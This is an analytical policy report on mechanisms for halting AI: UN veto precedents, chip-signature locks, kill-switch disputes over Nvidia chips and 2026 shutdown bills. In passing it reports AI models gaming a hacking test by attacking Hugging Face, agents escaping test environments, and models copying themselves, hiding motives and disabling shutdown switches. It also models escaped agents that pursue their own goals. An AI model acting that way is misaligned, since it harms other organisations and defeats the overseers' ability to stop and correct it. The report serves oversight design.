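| Iran sanctions relief, 2025 | Sanctions returned | Russia and China | France, Germany and Britain |
| Iran expert panel, 2026 | Monitoring ended | The United States and its allies | Russia and China |
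| Syrian aid, 2014–2023 | The crossings closed | The supporters of the aid | Russia |

In each case the side that preferred the reversion point made demands, and the other side made most of the offers. Iran signed an agreement with the inspectors during the 30 days, and the supporters of Syrian aid gave up crossings. France, Germany and Britain asked Iran for steps that the deal's supporters also wanted, at least in principle, but Russia wanted the aid operation itself reduced, so each concession left the aid's supporters with less to protect at the next deadline.

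### Whether frequent renewal helps the refuser

The Soufan Center, a security research organisation, blames the closing of the crossings on the annual renewals and friction among the permanent members. The record supports both parts of that explanation. The operation kept all its crossings through five renewals before 2020, so renewal dates alone had little effect while Russia was willing to let the aid continue.

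The cuts from 12 months to six are a better test because they created two extra deadlines. Russia used the July 2020 deadline to remove a crossing but asked for nothing comparable in January 2023. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but Russia's repeated requests for six months when others wanted 12 are suggestive. It may have wanted more chances to bargain, or just for the operation to end sooner. Six months from July also put the next deadline in January, when a halt would do the most harm.

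A simple model shows when frequency matters. Suppose that a halt costs the others *D* for every week it lasts, plus a fixed cost *F* each time the operation has to stop and start again. The refuser loses nothing, and a refusal lasts for one renewal period of *T* weeks. By the formula for the price of a signature, one renewal then costs (*DT* + *F*) / 2. There are 52/*T* renewals a year, so the refuser can collect

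(52/*T*) × (*DT* + *F*) / 2 = 26*D* + 26*F*/*T*.

The first part does not depend on the renewal period, because a weekly permission comes up for sale 52 times as often as a yearly one but is worth 1/52 as much. The second part rises with the frequency of renewal. The refuser collects *F*/2 a year with yearly renewals, *F* with six-monthly ones and 26*F* with weekly ones. Frequent renewal therefore helps a refuser most when even a short stop causes large losses. *F* would probably be very high for hospitals and banks that lost their AI systems for a day.

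The model assumes that the others believe the threat every time. A signer who made demands every week might soon lose credibility, and the others would have many opportunities to retaliate. They would also have a strong reason to find a way to do without the signature.

### The case for frequent renewal

Bringing aid across a border against a government's wishes is a serious step, and there is a good argument for making the Council reconsider it regularly, because the war may end or the government may become willing to let aid through. Renewal also kept the Council informed, since the secretary-general had to brief it every month and report on whether aid was reaching people. In 2014, Russia would probably have refused a permission with no end date. The ten-year limit may have made the snapback possible for the same reason.

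If a Security Council measure has no expiry date, a permanent member that supports it can veto its removal and never has to argue for keeping it. France, Britain or the United States can now keep the sanctions on Iran in place for decades this way, whatever Iran does.

In Syria, however, the mandate expired while the aid was still needed. The Council had recognised in January 2023 that humanitarian needs were at their highest since the war began in 2011. In July, members disagreed mostly about the length and terms of the renewal, and 13 of the 15 wanted the mandate to continue. The 2021 renewal handled this better because it required a review after six months but let the aid continue for the full year without a new vote.

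### International bodies that sign every week

Each of the three bodies in Buterin's scheme would need a rule for deciding whether to sign, and that rule would have its own default. If a body's members had to agree by consensus every week, each member government would have a veto over the world's AI chips. With 15 members in each body, up to 45 governments would have this veto. If the staff signed automatically unless the members voted to refuse, no vote would be needed in ordinary weeks, but in a body with the Council's rules a single permanent member could keep the chips running by vetoing the refusal.

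A body could borrow from the snapback instead. Its staff would keep signing weekly permissions until 30 days after a member complained, then stop unless the members voted to continue. This would confine the bargaining to the weeks after a complaint and give everyone time to examine the evidence. But a halt could take up to 37 days, because the last permission could run for another week, and one member with a veto could still force a halt.

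The Council also tends to renew at the last minute or late. Of the six Syrian renewal deadlines from January 2020 onwards, it met two with a day to spare and one on the last day. It missed two others by a day or two before renewing, and it missed the last altogether. The short delays did little harm in Syria, where an aid agency could hold its trucks for a day. A chip whose permission expired would shut off within a day, unless its design included a grace period of a week.

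Security Council Report notes that the Syrian compromises sometimes depended on "constructively ambiguous text", which let each side claim that it had not given in. A cryptographic signature cannot be ambiguous, and a government cannot argue with the chip that checks it. Russia and China have treated the sanctions on Iran as void since 2025, which has weakened them. A signature requirement would be much harder to evade in that way, but it would enforce a mistaken or unlawful refusal just as strictly, so a government's chips would stay off even if it won the legal argument.

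## Chinese fears of a remote off switch in Nvidia chips

In July 2025 Chinese officials asked Nvidia, the American company whose processors run much of the world's AI, whether the chips it sold in China had a backdoor. No public evidence shows that they did. Chinese companies and their government still had to decide how to respond to a remote off switch that might exist, or that a later American law might require.

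### A tracking bill and a summons

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have taken many there anyway. On 15 May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act to make smuggling harder. According to Legis1, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. In a second stage of the Senate version, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the department would study further measures and could make chipmakers adopt them within two years. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* noted that the bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches.

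That summer the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, then summoned the company to explain whether the H20 had a back door. Officials also asked about spyware, according to APH Networks' *Nvidia says its chips don’t have backdoors*.

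The timing makes the summons hard to interpret. American law no longer kept the H20 out of China and so could not explain why Beijing was discouraging purchases. Beijing may have been genuinely worried about back doors, but new H20 supplies also threatened Chinese chipmakers, and a public summons could deter Nvidia's customers.

### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia answered on 5 August in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Its processors, wrote its chief security officer, "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He gave several reasons why they never should:

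- A built-in switch would be a gift to hackers, who could use one flaw to shut down machines everywhere. Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres.
- The US government had tried something similar in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted messages but let officials obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the official way in destroyed users' confidence.
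- A phone's remote-wipe feature is a poor comparison because it is optional and the owner controls it. A kill switch in a chip would be more like a car whose dealer kept a remote control for the parking brake.

These are good arguments against a secret switch controlled by one company or government. They are weaker against a lock like Buterin's, which every buyer would know about and which would not be on the hardware in hospital scanners. However, an attacker could still stop every chip that has the lock by preventing one signer from signing. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since it wanted to keep selling to China.

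The denial could not settle the matter, because a buyer can hardly prove that none of a chip's billions of transistors responds to a hidden command. Even if the denial was true of the chips of 2025, it does not rule out a later change. Petrie estimates that a software update could add a lock to a chip that left the factory without one. The chip's owner could refuse all updates, but would then miss the security fixes they contain.

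### The Chip Security Act by December 2026

Lawmakers had begun to soften the bill before China complained. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, extended the deadline to a year and required chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them. The new wording could cover inspections, which help to secure a chip without changing it.

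In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill the following week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In June Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The Commerce Department could choose among several ways to check that nobody had diverted a chip:

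- periodic audits at the buyer's site
- periodic statements by an American or other trusted company that it could account for all its chips
- "pings", or signals between the chip and a trusted server in a known place
- any other method that gave significant confidence

The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The amendment states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (restricting where a chip works), or physical changes to hardware for location checks.

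The kill-switch clause does not direct the department to require a kill switch, but it does not ban one either. The same amendment would have the department study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of exported chips and would let it later require "enhanced" mechanisms. A court might well read the clause as a sign that Congress did not want a kill switch, but a Chinese company that expected worse relations with Washington would have less reason to rely on the clause.

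Supporters at the Center for AI Safety argue that location checks would increase American exports, because officials could approve more sales without fearing that the chips would end up in China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the bill for requiring only periodic audits. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence first, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits.

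The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of measures to restrict chip sales to China while negotiators were still working on the defence bill.

### Tracking, licensing and disabling

The dispute ran together three capabilities that would give an outsider very different degrees of power over a chip:

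| Capability | If the chip loses contact | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting its location | It keeps running, and someone may investigate | Feasible in software, by most accounts; Congress may require it for some exports |
| Needing a renewed licence | It stops when the licence runs out | Proposed; nobody has built a complete system |
| Obeying a command to shut down | It keeps running | Chinese officials have alleged it, and Nvidia denies it |

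A ping locates a chip by timing its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and outside mainland China. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The method works only if the reply comes from that chip, so the chip must sign it with a secret key.

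A late or missing reply is weak evidence that a chip is in China, because the chip may be switched off or the network may be slow. Huizenga's amendment would let the department require a report when a check failed, after a reasonable time for repairs. The chip would keep working in the meantime. Location checks are therefore a way to find smuggled chips, but disabling those chips would require some other authority.

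Washington already has one such power that does not depend on anything inside a chip. Many Chinese companies use American chips abroad, through subsidiaries or by renting them from data centres. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that sales to such subsidiaries need a licence. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites an industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may already have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad. The department did not order data centres to stop using these chips, and it let suppliers keep servicing them.

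The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new rule that requires a licence for advanced chips if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. A data centre that loses permission to serve a Chinese customer can close the account, which is a more immediate danger than a hidden switch for companies that rent their chips abroad.

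### Chinese limits on Chinese buyers

The clearest evidence of Beijing's attitude comes from the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. American rules had presumed that officials would refuse to license its export to China. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Washington then approved sales to ten Chinese companies.

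The conditions were unlikely to reassure a suspicious buyer. A Taiwanese company makes the H200, but each chip bound for China first had to enter the United States for laboratory testing and incur a 25 per cent tariff, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains. There is no public evidence of tampering during these tests, but a buyer who feared it would have preferred chips shipped directly from Taiwan.

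Beijing then imposed limits of its own. In July 2026 officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending approval to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

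A government afraid of an off switch might choose this split between training and inference. Stopping the chips used for training would delay China's next models, but stopping the chips used for inference would immediately shut down services that people and businesses relied on. A government that wants to help its own chipmakers might also choose it, because the H200 is particularly useful for training and Chinese chips cannot yet match it. The reported reason for the limits was dependence on American technology, which could refer to either motive or to the simpler fear that Washington would stop selling the chips.

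Later that month Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Accept, stockpile, smuggle or build

Left to themselves, Chinese companies seem willing to accept the risk. They bought $2.4 billion of licensed chips from Nvidia in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Reuters reports in *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) that the three companies also ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, a weaker product that export rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Orders can exaggerate demand when a product is scarce. 杨 (2026) writes in *传字节、阿里、腾讯订购超300万张英伟达GPU，总价逾350亿美元* that Chinese customers had ordered over six million cards in total, twice Nvidia's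 maximum expected output for 2027, and that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the orders. Still, these companies would not compete this hard for American hardware if they seriously expected an American off switch.

A simple calculation suggests why a company might worry less than its government. Suppose a chip has a useful life of four years and its buyer sees a 10 per cent chance, at the start of each year, that someone will switch it off for good. Its expected working life falls to

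0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ ≈ 3.1 years,

which makes it worth about 23 per cent less. A company that needs computing now can live with that. The average loss to the country is also 23 per cent, but every company would suffer it at the same moment, probably during a crisis with the United States.

Stockpiling chips helps if the seller stops delivering, but a hidden switch could disable the whole stock. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are also poor evidence of stockpiling, since they were there because Beijing would not let them into the mainland.

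Smuggling does not protect a buyer from a switch either, because a smuggled Nvidia chip is the same as one sold legally. Export controls explain most of the smuggling. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. China's own import limits now encourage smuggling as well. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. If fear of a switch had reduced what buyers would pay by something like 23 per cent, a rise that large would hide the effect. The Chip Security Act could add another motive for smuggling, since some buyers might use smugglers to stay out of an American register of chips.

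China can remove the danger of a remote off switch only by building its own chips, and only if it trusts its own designers. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market by August. But export controls had already given China reason to develop those chips for years, regardless of any concern about a kill switch. China's limits on the H200 are better evidence of distrust, because it turned away chips that the United States was willing to sell, though fear of a switch is only one of several possible motives.

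### Locks on another country's machines

Nuclear locks caused less distrust between countries because a state usually fits them to its own weapons and keeps the codes. China's position most resembles that of the European allies whose aircraft carried American bombs locked with American codes. But the allies never owned those bombs and would otherwise have had none, whereas a Chinese company pays for its chips and expects to use them every day.

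States have been much warier of outside control over weapons they regard as their own. Britain gets its Trident missiles from the United States but needs no American code to launch them. Strategic Air Command would not accept a destruct code for its missiles, even one held by Americans. China has a stronger reason to refuse an off switch in an American chip, because its rival would have designed the switch and might hold the codes from the start.

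### A halt that binds everyone

Buterin's remedy is to put the same lock on everyone's chips. He wrote in *d/acc* that export controls follow a "we trust our side, but not the other side" philosophy. The Chip Security Act fits that description because its requirements apply to exported chips but not to those in the United States. The weekly signature would apply to everyone's chips, so the United States could not stop China's without stopping its own.

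Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that governments accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear programs when these were part of an agreement. Nearly all states disclosed where their civil nuclear plants were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. China might likewise agree to report where its chips are if America did the same. Baker expects the users of AI chips to fear that inspections will let in spies and saboteurs, and thinks engineers need to develop secure inspection methods first.

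These precedents are for counting and inspecting, however. Neither superpower let the other disable its missiles, so the precedents support mutual location checks much better than a mutual off switch.

Equal rules would also leave open who makes the hardware. If China bought its locked chips from Nvidia, it would have to trust that they contained no second, secret lock. China could insist on making the security chip itself, but then the United States would suspect that China could run its machines without signatures. Each side would need to inspect the other's designs and factories.

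Cutting both countries' computing by the same percentage also affects them differently. Suppose one country has ten million AI chips and its rival has two million. After a 90 per cent cut, the leader has one million and the rival has 200,000. The leader still has five times as many, and the rival has lost a year or two in which it might have caught up. The leader gives up more computing, but the rival may see the pause as a way to keep it behind.

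### Throttling trade to get a deal

Salib and Simon Goldstein published *How to Make an AI Deal With China* in October 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of the most advanced AI. They argue that China will not agree to a pace that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling trade to obtain a deal that binds both sides. Like Buterin, they want a mutual agreement, but they expect to need pressure to get one.

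Chinese companies want American chips, as the tripled price of H200 servers shows, so a threat to cut off supply has some force. But Beijing had already refused most of the H200s available to it. It let in small numbers while hundreds of thousands waited in Hong Kong, and by mid-November Nvidia was shipping none. China would lose little if the H200 were withheld now, because it has already chosen to forgo most of them. Threatening the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, or offering chips better than the H200, would probably be more effective.

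The threat also has to be believable. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Chinese negotiators could reasonably doubt that a government in a hurry to sell would stop for long. The November rule on rented computing and the support in Congress for tighter limits make the threat more believable.

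Every threat to cut off American chips gives China another reason to replace them, which weakens the next threat. If substitutes reduced the harm from a cut-off by a fifth each year, the threat would lose about half its force in three years. Cutting off the chips too early would be worse, because the threat works only while China has something left to lose by refusing a deal or something to regain by accepting one. If Congress writes the limits into law, a president will also find it harder to offer to lift them in return for China's agreement.

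## Proposals for government AI shutdown orders in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so in effect it had to shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government had enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent rules for using it.

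A stop order like this works without special chips or agreement from foreign governments. But this one also cut off American users, whom it did not name. For them, it was a false halt unless the Commerce Department had foreseen the effect.

The Commerce Department was relying on export-control law, which governs who may receive a technology. Such law is better suited to a model that is dangerous in foreign hands than to one that is dangerous wherever it runs. Several American politicians have since proposed shutdown powers designed for AI.

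### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July. That week OpenAI had disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to a hacking test, according to Semafor. The bill would work like this:

1. An AI company must be able to stop its model from answering users, suspend particular accounts, end all access and shut the model down.
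2. If the company learns of a "covered incident", it has 15 days to report it to the Secretary of Homeland Security.
3. The secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and decides whether such an incident has occurred. If so, the secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown.
4. The company carries out the order, keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its records, warns users and confirms that it has complied. Officials then verify this, for example by inspecting the site.
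5. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary has five days to answer. It can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking the secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order.

The secretary needs nobody else's agreement, so the bill has a single holder.

A covered incident is any of the following, outside testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
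- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the model of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The second trigger applies only after there are already ten victims. The fourth could apply very early, perhaps when a programming assistant disables a safety check to finish a job sooner, although the secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

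*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a power to slow or stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred". An official with strong evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster could not act under this section unless the model had already done something on its list of triggers. However, the third and fourth triggers are broad enough that such a model would often have met one of them already.

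OpenAI could also argue that the bill's testing exemption covers an attack like the one OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face during an evaluation. The bill leaves out incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left, but it sets no such condition for other structured testing.

### Which companies the Act would cover

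The bill applies to a model if its development used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. By Sastry and colleagues' H100 figures, 10²⁶ operations take about 94 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At $1, it buys slightly more than 10²⁶, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than that in training.

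The bill would cover fewer models as computing became cheaper. The secretary could correct this in the annual update the bill requires for both definitions. "Development" may include experiments as well as the final training run, which would bring in some models with cheaper final runs.

The revenue test leaves out a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers. It also seems to leave out an army that runs its own model, which is the case Buterin worries about most.

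A company that ignored an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic was spending about $110 million a day on compute by the third quarter of 2026, so a company of that size could afford to pay for a while if it thought the order was wrong. A company that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day and could not afford the fine. The attorney general could also sue, and a judge's order would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

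The bill has no rule for ending an order. If the secretary does nothing, the model runs before an order but stays off after one. A request to reconsider also fails if the secretary does not answer it within five days. The company would then be in much the same position as the owner of an idle Japanese reactor, except that it would have a written order to challenge in court.

### California's order and recommendations

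Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a kill-switch requirement in 2024. He returned to the idea after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom's executive order of 18 September gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes in the law, including a way to require a kill switch. The order did not itself require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

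Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations, which appeared on 18 November. Companies would have to prepare plans for containing and shutting down their models, with independent verification, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), this power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, so the company would get the first chance to act.

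| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Status | House bill, introduced 23 July 2026 | Advice to the legislature, which returns on 7 December 2026 |
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| Who carries it out | The company | The company, under a verified plan |
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |
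| Speed | No fixed deadline for the shutdown | "Immediate" |
| How it ends | No rule | For the legislature to settle |
| Who can appeal | The company, to the secretary or a federal court | For the legislature to settle |

California's next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed parts of the report, including its discussion of independent evaluation.

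Other proposals are less developed. On 19 November three members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that officials would have to judge under pressure whether a situation meets this standard or counts as an "emergency" under California's. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists a Senate proposal, S. 5417, with Lieu's bill and California's order among recent proposals to require kill switches.

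### From one chip to a whole network

The term "kill switch" covers many different measures. Feldgoise and colleagues group them by the level at which they act, and each level has both precise and blunt options. The table combines their examples with the actions in Lieu's bill, and its last column gives the party most likely to have control.

| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Who could carry it out |
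|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Suspend one account | End access for every user | The company that offers the model |
| Network | Block one internet address for a time | Cut the connections between many addresses | Network operators |
| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data centre | The data centre's owner |

The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model to break into banks, the company can close the account, and a network operator can block the criminal's address. If an AI agent has escaped without its developer's knowledge, closing accounts achieves nothing. Officials might need firms that have never worked together to carry out several of the broader stops at once.

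Before giving an order, an official therefore has to find out where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who can carry that out and how to check that it worked. Suppose an escaped agent is running in one of 20 data centres and nobody knows which. Closing one at random has a 5 per cent chance of stopping it. Closing all 20 will stop it, but 19 of those closures will be unnecessary. If investigators can narrow the search to two, closing both will stop the agent with only one unnecessary closure.

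Lieu's bill deals mainly with the first level. Its orders go to companies that offer a model and earn at least $500 million from it, so they would not reach a small data centre with an escaped copy on its rented machines. Semafor reports that models have already tried to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the switch. Any of these could make an order fail even if the company obeyed it. The bill treats all three as grounds for an order, but the order may come too late if a copy has already escaped.

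Attackers could also target a shutdown mechanism. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects to such mechanisms, and General Power had a similar worry about destruct mechanisms on missiles. The objection is weaker against Lieu's bill than against a switch built into every chip, because the order goes to a company's staff, who can telephone Washington to check that it is genuine. An attacker would have to fool the staff or break into the company's own controls, and would then stop only that company's models.

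### An absent, misinformed or captured official

If the secretary is ill, out of contact or undecided, AI keeps running, just as a missile without a destruct mechanism keeps flying after launch. But the company can still stop the AI without an order. An acting secretary could also take over, so absence is probably the least serious of the three problems.

Misinformation is more likely, because the official depends on others for evidence. Lieu's bill gives the company 15 days to report an incident. California's panel wants to cut the state's 15-day limit for critical incidents to 48 hours. Auditors could supply independent evidence, but the companies usually hire them. Rif Saurous, who works for the auditor METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies. The panel suggests that state officials could assign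 the evaluations instead. In September it was also considering whether to place independent reviewers inside the companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

A captured official might refuse to act, in which case a company would need to win over only one administration to be safe from a federal order. The Secretary of Homeland Security works for the president, and President Trump wants to speed up AI development. An official might also act too readily, for instance to hurt a company that had offended the president or to help its rival. Lieu's bill guards better against this than against inaction. An order must rest on a finding that an incident occurred, the secretary must report it to Congress, and a court can review it, but nobody can appeal a decision not to act.

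Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, write that it is still "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. That description fits California's recommendations. Lieu's bill clearly specifies who would give the order and partly specifies what it would cover and when, but its loss-of-control trigger leaves a great deal to the secretary's discretion.

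### The September calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI made similar calls. Trump described the calls as a "conspiracy". Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology executives also urged the United Nations to act.

A call for everyone to slow down does not bind any one company, and no outside body has clear power to enforce it. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers and researchers to rivals, which may be why the executives turned to the United Nations.

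Lieu's bill would not fill this gap. It applies after an incident with a particular model, so a company that had shut down one model could go on training the next. Two other proposals come closer:

- California's panel wants the state to be able to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Companies would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which would give officials something to measure.
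- The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled on 23 September would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry.

Neither is law, and American rules alone would not slow a Chinese company.

### Stop orders and weekly signatures

A stop order avoids the false halts that would occur under Buterin's proposal whenever the weekly signature failed to arrive, a risk of 14.5 per cent a year on the earlier figures. Officials could still order a halt by mistake. If a secretary did so once every ten years on average, the yearly risk would still be about 10 per cent, but the mistake would usually stop one company's model rather than chips worldwide.

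**Missed halts.** Here the stop order does much worse. Suppose that the danger is real, that there is an 80 per cent chance of the holders learning about it in time, and that each holder who learns of it has a 50 per cent chance of judging it correctly. Suppose also that a shutdown order has an 80 per cent chance of working, since the model may have escaped, and that the chip lock always works. The chance of a halt is then:

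- one official with a stop order: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32 per cent
- three signers, any of whom can refuse: 0.8 × 0.875 = 70 per cent

The second figure overstates how well a signature requirement would work, because a real lock could fail and the signers might all make the same mistake. Giving a second official the power to order a stop would make a halt more likely. If California had this power and judged independently of Washington, the chance of a halt would rise to 48 per cent (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8), provided both governments had the same chance of learning about the danger and could reach the company.

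A cooperative company can shut down its own service within hours of an official's decision, whereas refusing a signature can take a week to stop the chips. A stop order can lose this advantage if the official has to wait for information. If the official first learns of the problem from the company's report on day 15, the model has already run for two weeks. Under California's 48-hour reporting limit, the official could order a shutdown on day two, while a signer who got the same report and refused to sign might not stop the chips until day nine.

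A company subject only to stop orders needs no renewal to keep operating, so an official cannot demand concessions in exchange for one. An official could still threaten to issue an order, but under Lieu's bill would have to find that an incident had occurred and defend that finding in court. The official gains bargaining power once the order is in place. With no rule for ending it, a secretary could keep a model off until the company made an unrelated concession, and the company might give in before a court ruled.

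The signature would apply to chips in every country that accepted the lock, but China has strong reasons to refuse it. A stop order needs no treaty. It can take effect worldwide, as the June order did, if the government has power over the company that controls the model. It has much less effect on a model whose weights anyone can download, because people abroad can run their own copies.

### One model in three countries

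Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, with 500 in country A, 300 in country B and 200 in country C. The copies start to conceal their actions and work towards a goal of their own. All three governments learn of this at the same time. Country A orders a shutdown that takes effect after six hours, and country B orders one that takes effect after a day. Country C's government thinks the evidence is weak and refuses to act.

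The copies in A run for a quarter of a day, for a total of 125 copy-days, and those in B add 300. After that, the 200 copies in C add 200 copy-days every day while C refuses.

Suppose instead that all the chips need a weekly signature from each government. A refuses to renew when the current permission has five days left. All 1,000 copies run for those five days, a total of 5,000 copy-days, and then all of them stop, including those in C.

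| Time since the discovery | Copy-days under stop orders | Copy-days under weekly signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 625 | 1,000 |
| 5 days | 1,425 | 5,000 |
| 23 days | 5,025 | 5,000 |
| 60 days | 12,425 | 5,000 |

Stop orders leave less of the model running for about the first 23 days, and the signature is better after that. This assumes that each copy does the same harm every day. If a few hundred copies are enough for the model to cause its maximum harm, the shutdowns in A and B may achieve little.

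The result also depends on who controls the copies in C. If the company is based in A and can switch them off remotely, A's order stops all 1,000 within six hours even if C refuses, unless C can seize the machines. If C has its own copy of the weights and enough spare chips, it can start 800 more copies as soon as A and B shut theirs down. The total then stays at about 1,000, and the signature is better from the sixth day on.

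Under the signature, A's refusal would also stop every other AI system on industrial chips in all three countries, perhaps including those that C's hospitals and banks use. C would have good reason to build chips without the lock before the next dispute. Under stop orders, C would keep its AI industry and might gain customers from A and B. This would reward C for refusing and put pressure on A and B to lift their orders.

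A and B could still block the network addresses of the data centres in C that run the model, which would make it harder for the copies to attack anything in A or B. The block would also cut off other services in those data centres, and it would not protect people in C.
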